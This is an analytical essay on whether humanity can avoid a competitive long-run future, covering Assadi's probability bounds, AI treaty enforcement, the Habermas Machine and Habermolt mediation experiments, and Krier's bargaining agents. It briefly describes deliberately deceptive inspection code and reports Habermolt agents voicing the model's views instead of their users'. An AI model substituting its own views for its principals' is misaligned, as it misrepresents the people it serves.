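Even if the chance is the last, it doesn't follow that taking it should be humanity's highest priority. Suppose that missing it would cost $V$ unless a later chance makes up for it, which happens with probability $r$. The expected loss is then $(1-r)V$. Say there is a 10 per cent probability that this chance is the last, so that $r = 0$, and that otherwise $r = 0.9$. The expected loss from missing it is

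$$0.1 \times V + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times V = 0.19\,V$$

More than half of this comes from the unlikely case where the chance is the last one, so the commenter is right that an improbable claim can deserve a lot of attention.

But a priority also depends on what effort can achieve, which Assadi measures by how far the best reasonably achievable effort would lower the risk. He suspects that it wouldn't lower the risk of an unchosen future by much. The people most worried about such a future tend to believe that decision-makers rarely shape history, and that belief should make them doubt that they can shape it themselves.

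Suppose a campaign for coordination makes humanity 0.1 percentage points less likely to miss its last chance at control, while spending the same money on preventing pandemics makes extinction 1 percentage point less likely. Extinction would lose at least $V$, because it also ends any chance of control. Preventing pandemics is then at least ten times as valuable as the campaign, even if everyone is certain that this chance is the last.

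### Three ways to escape competition

Any of Assadi's three conditions might prevent an evolutionary future. A *world government* would have a monopoly on legitimate force, so it could ban a practice everywhere, even one that gave a great advantage. *Strong multilateral coordination*, as in Alanya and the ozone treaty, requires many actors to agree. A *strong defensive advantage* does not require agreement.

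States might form a world government voluntarily by giving more power to international bodies. Today these bodies mostly can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can give or withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but it can't send troops.

Conquest is the other route, and AI might open it by making one country much richer than the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. This seems too high. Britain's output rose from 1/99 to 15/85 of the rest of the world's, about a 17-fold increase, and the same increase would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75 per cent. Wealth may not be enough for conquest anyway. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's,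 but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its wealth would.

A world government would also have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

Assadi adds the internet as an example of coordination without a ruler, because its many networks agree on routes for data although no central authority can force them to. His example of defensive advantage is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, who kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe may similarly isolate groups of galaxies. A community could compete hard until it was safe and only then live as it wished, but it would have to give up a lot in the meantime and still want the same things at the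 end.

### A lower bound

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, then its probability must be at least the probability that all three are absent. With $W$ for world government, $C$ for coordination and $D$ for defensive advantage, this gives

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } C)$$

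The vertical bar means "given that". If the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, then out of 100 possible futures, 70 have no world government, 42 of those also have no strong coordination, and 21 of those also have no defensive advantage. The lower bound is therefore 0.21.

The true figure could be higher, because a world government might collapse too soon or let competition continue. It could also be lower if the assumption of inevitability is wrong. If competition were harmless or weak in a fifth of those 21 futures, the bound would fall to 0.168. Assadi also leaves out futures in which humanity first dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI. If those have a probability of 10 per cent, the figure falls from 0.21 to 0.189 (0.21 × 0.9).

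He wants to show that only someone very confident about the future can dismiss this possibility. If all three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 0.22 for the bound to fall to 1 per cent. That means being 78 per cent confident at each step that the condition will hold. Few people could justify such confidence about the very long run, though it is less extreme than Assadi's argument might suggest.

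Aligned AI could change these numbers in either direction. If it made coordination easier and halved the second probability to 0.3, the bound would fall from 0.21 to 0.105. If it also helped attackers and raised the third probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the bound would rise to 0.168.

### How could AI help rivals to agree?

Wars often destroy things that both sides wanted to keep. Suppose countries A and B both claim land worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. If they agree that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

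Now suppose A thinks its chance is 80 per cent and B thinks its own is 60 per cent. A will accept no less than 70 and B no less than 50. Their demands add up to 120, so they fight. An AI that both sides trusted could help by making better forecasts. Assadi points out that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Austria and Russia had understood that they were starting a total war.

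But each side often has good reason to keep its information secret. The United States can't easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping an enemy plan one. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and Assadi thinks something like it might eventually solve this kind of problem.

The countries also have to keep their agreement. If A gets 60 per cent of the land, it may become stronger and demand the rest. Assadi discusses two remedies. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the treaty, or they could jointly build "treaty bots", autonomous robots that enforce it.

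A treaty bot can't obey either country alone, because that country could order it to stop. It has to take orders only from both governments together, just as an army's AI could require orders from both the president and the legislature. Each government must also be sure that the other hasn't tampered with the machine.

Deliberate flaws in software can be hard to detect by reading its code, as the 2015 Underhanded C Contest demonstrated. Contestants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked sound to expert judges but was designed to give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AIs to prove their good faith by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that if these AIs resemble today's systems, their code may be almost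 as hard to understand as a human brain.

AI could also preserve an agreement after the people who made it have died. Values change partly because new generations disagree with the ones they replace. An AI doesn't age, and its operators can copy it and correct errors in the copies. If its goals drift, the operators may be able to restore an earlier version. A treaty or constitution entrusted to such AIs might keep its original meaning for a very long time.

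Kulveit's answer to the Mechanize essay, that humanity is becoming a better-coordinated agent, depends on possibilities like these. He argues that a civilisation that coordinated well enough could choose which of the possible technologies to develop. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people making human labour worthless. One reader replied that the first group has almost no chance of winning.

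Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, had made a point similar to Kulveit's two years earlier, in 2023. He described a future in which people hand power to largely obedient AIs. He thought this probably wouldn't happen, mainly because people could ask honest AIs to predict the problem and suggest remedies, but he wasn't sure people would manage to carry those remedies out.

### Experiments with AI mediators

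So far, researchers have tested whether AI can help strangers agree on a short text, which is a much easier task than making peace between rival states. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested with 5,734 participants in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

People in groups of up to five each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. After the members voted and criticised the winner, the system wrote revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

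Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a small advantage over the 50 per cent expected by chance, but the machine took seconds, while human mediators took minutes. Disagreement also fell in the mediated groups but not in groups without a mediator. A demographically representative sample gave similar results.

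Speed matters because careful consultation can take a very long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reform of how American hospitals allocate donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and the public all gave their views, and most were pleased with the result, but the process took 20 years.

The paper also explains how the machine might serve larger groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a common statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. This plan is untested, and Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement acceptable to a thousand people may be too bland to be useful. A person would also find it hard to check whether the statements included opinions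 that no resident had expressed.

Other researchers question whether discussion should aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought it should, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views. A study reviewed in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) found that people were less willing to take part in a deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI.

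In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went further and let AI agents deliberate in people's place. Each agent interviewed its user, stored what it learned and joined debates, often without the user present. By the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions.

The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a measure of text similarity, opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, but it suggests that the agents were partly expressing the model's views instead of their users'.

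Users could correct their agents at any time, yet only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agent wrote, but some probably never looked. Low and colleagues also found that the most representative statements tended to be vague, and that agents were less likely to recognise the most specific statements as their own. AI models judged both representativeness and specificity, so this result needs checking with people.

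All these experiments concern talk. The participants had no armies or market share to lose, and no reason to break the agreement afterwards.

### Krier's bargaining agents

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier proposes using AI for deals in which people do have something at stake. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. Usually it isn't, because finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result cost more than the deal is worth. Krier expects personal AI agents to remove most of these costs.

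In one of his examples, the owner of a delivery truck wants to send it down a street where a child has asthma. Suppose the child's family values avoiding the fumes at 8 dollars. If the shortcut saves the owner 5 dollars, the truck goes another way. If it saves 12 dollars, the family's and owner's AI agents settle on a price between 8 and 12 dollars, and both sides gain. For a neighbour in labour on her way to hospital, the agents would drop the price to zero.

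Deals are harder to reach with larger groups. When a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in an area, one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests that each owner privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and that software combine these into a single offer at a common price. He claims that owners then have good reason to be honest, because exaggerating may prevent the deal and won't increase anyone's payment.

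This doesn't hold for the owner with the highest minimum. Suppose three owners would accept 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 dollars, and the developer would pay up to 50,000 each. The lowest common price that all three would accept is 30,000. If the third owner claims to need 45,000, the price rises to 45,000 and the developer still pays. Krier also proposes taxing owners on the price they claim, which would make exaggerating more expensive. The scheme therefore depends on somebody being able to collect that tax.

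The outcome also depends on who has which rights at the start. A poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash now, and *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that Coase's theorem doesn't cover whether the resulting distribution is fair. Krier would begin with existing law, let democratic politics change it, and give everyone vouchers for a basic agent. In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, a reader objects that the rich would still have better agents, and that the gap between agents might be much wider than the gap between people. Even an excellent agent can only bargain with what its owner has, which may be very little if the owner's work is no longer worth anything.

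Krier accepts that his system can't restrain a terrorist with a pathogen, and that it needs a state to enforce contracts. Nor can anyone force a ruler to keep a bargain. Krier answers that public, automated records would make theft and bribery more politically damaging. Such records may restrain an elected government, but a ruler with an obedient army would have little to fear from them. AI might even strengthen central planners. Hayek's case against them relied on local knowledge that nobody could write down, but AI may be able to record and use much of it.

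Krier's proposal is also an incomplete remedy for evolutionary futures, because the people who would suffer most from a bad long-run outcome mostly don't exist yet and so have no agents. For example, foragers who sold their land to farmers at a fair price would still have ended foraging for their descendants.

### Who would do the choosing?

If these tools worked and gave anyone lasting control of the future, it might be only a very small group. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a worldwide totalitarian state would be unusually stable because its rulers would never see a better way of life elsewhere and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi also mentions Hanson's suggestion that a world government might slowly "rot" without competition, and thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be safer than promoting a world government.

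Control by a few people could be wasteful as well as unjust. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes this point about goals that many people share but few would pay for alone. Suppose each person in power gets 1 unit of satisfaction from a dollar spent on a private project, and 0.01 from every dollar that anyone spends on a shared goal. If ten rulers agree to give a dollar each to the shared goal, each gets only 0.1, so they do better spending on private projects. If a thousand people make the same agreement, each gets 10. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, but warns against dividing government so much that nobody can organise such agreements.

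Even a broad majority could make its mistakes permanent. If the British Parliament of 1750 could have preserved its values indefinitely, it might have preserved the slave trade. C. S. Lewis feared that a few people would shape all later generations as a poultry-keeper shapes young birds, for purposes the birds know nothing about. In a comment on *The Choice Transition*, one of its authors replied that steering requires neither a ruling minority nor perfect control over people's descendants. That is true, but the technology that would let a society restore an AI's earlier goals would also be very useful to a ruling minority.

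Garfinkel notes that missing the opportunity is bad only if the people who would have taken it would have chosen a better future than the default. Suppose the default is worth 5, a wise permanent choice 10 and a foolish one 0. Choosing is then better on average than accepting the default only if the chance of choosing wisely is above one half. If people could undo a foolish choice and return to the default, choosing would never be worse than accepting it.

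*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* suggests a similar approach, which it calls *viatopia*. People would aim for a society that is well placed to find out what the best future is, instead of deciding that now. Such a society would have, for example, wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war.

But an agreement that any member can freely leave won't restrain competition, because the first to leave gains an advantage. The rules would have to be hard for one member to escape but possible for all members to change together. The ozone treaty, with its trade restrictions and later revisions, came close to this.
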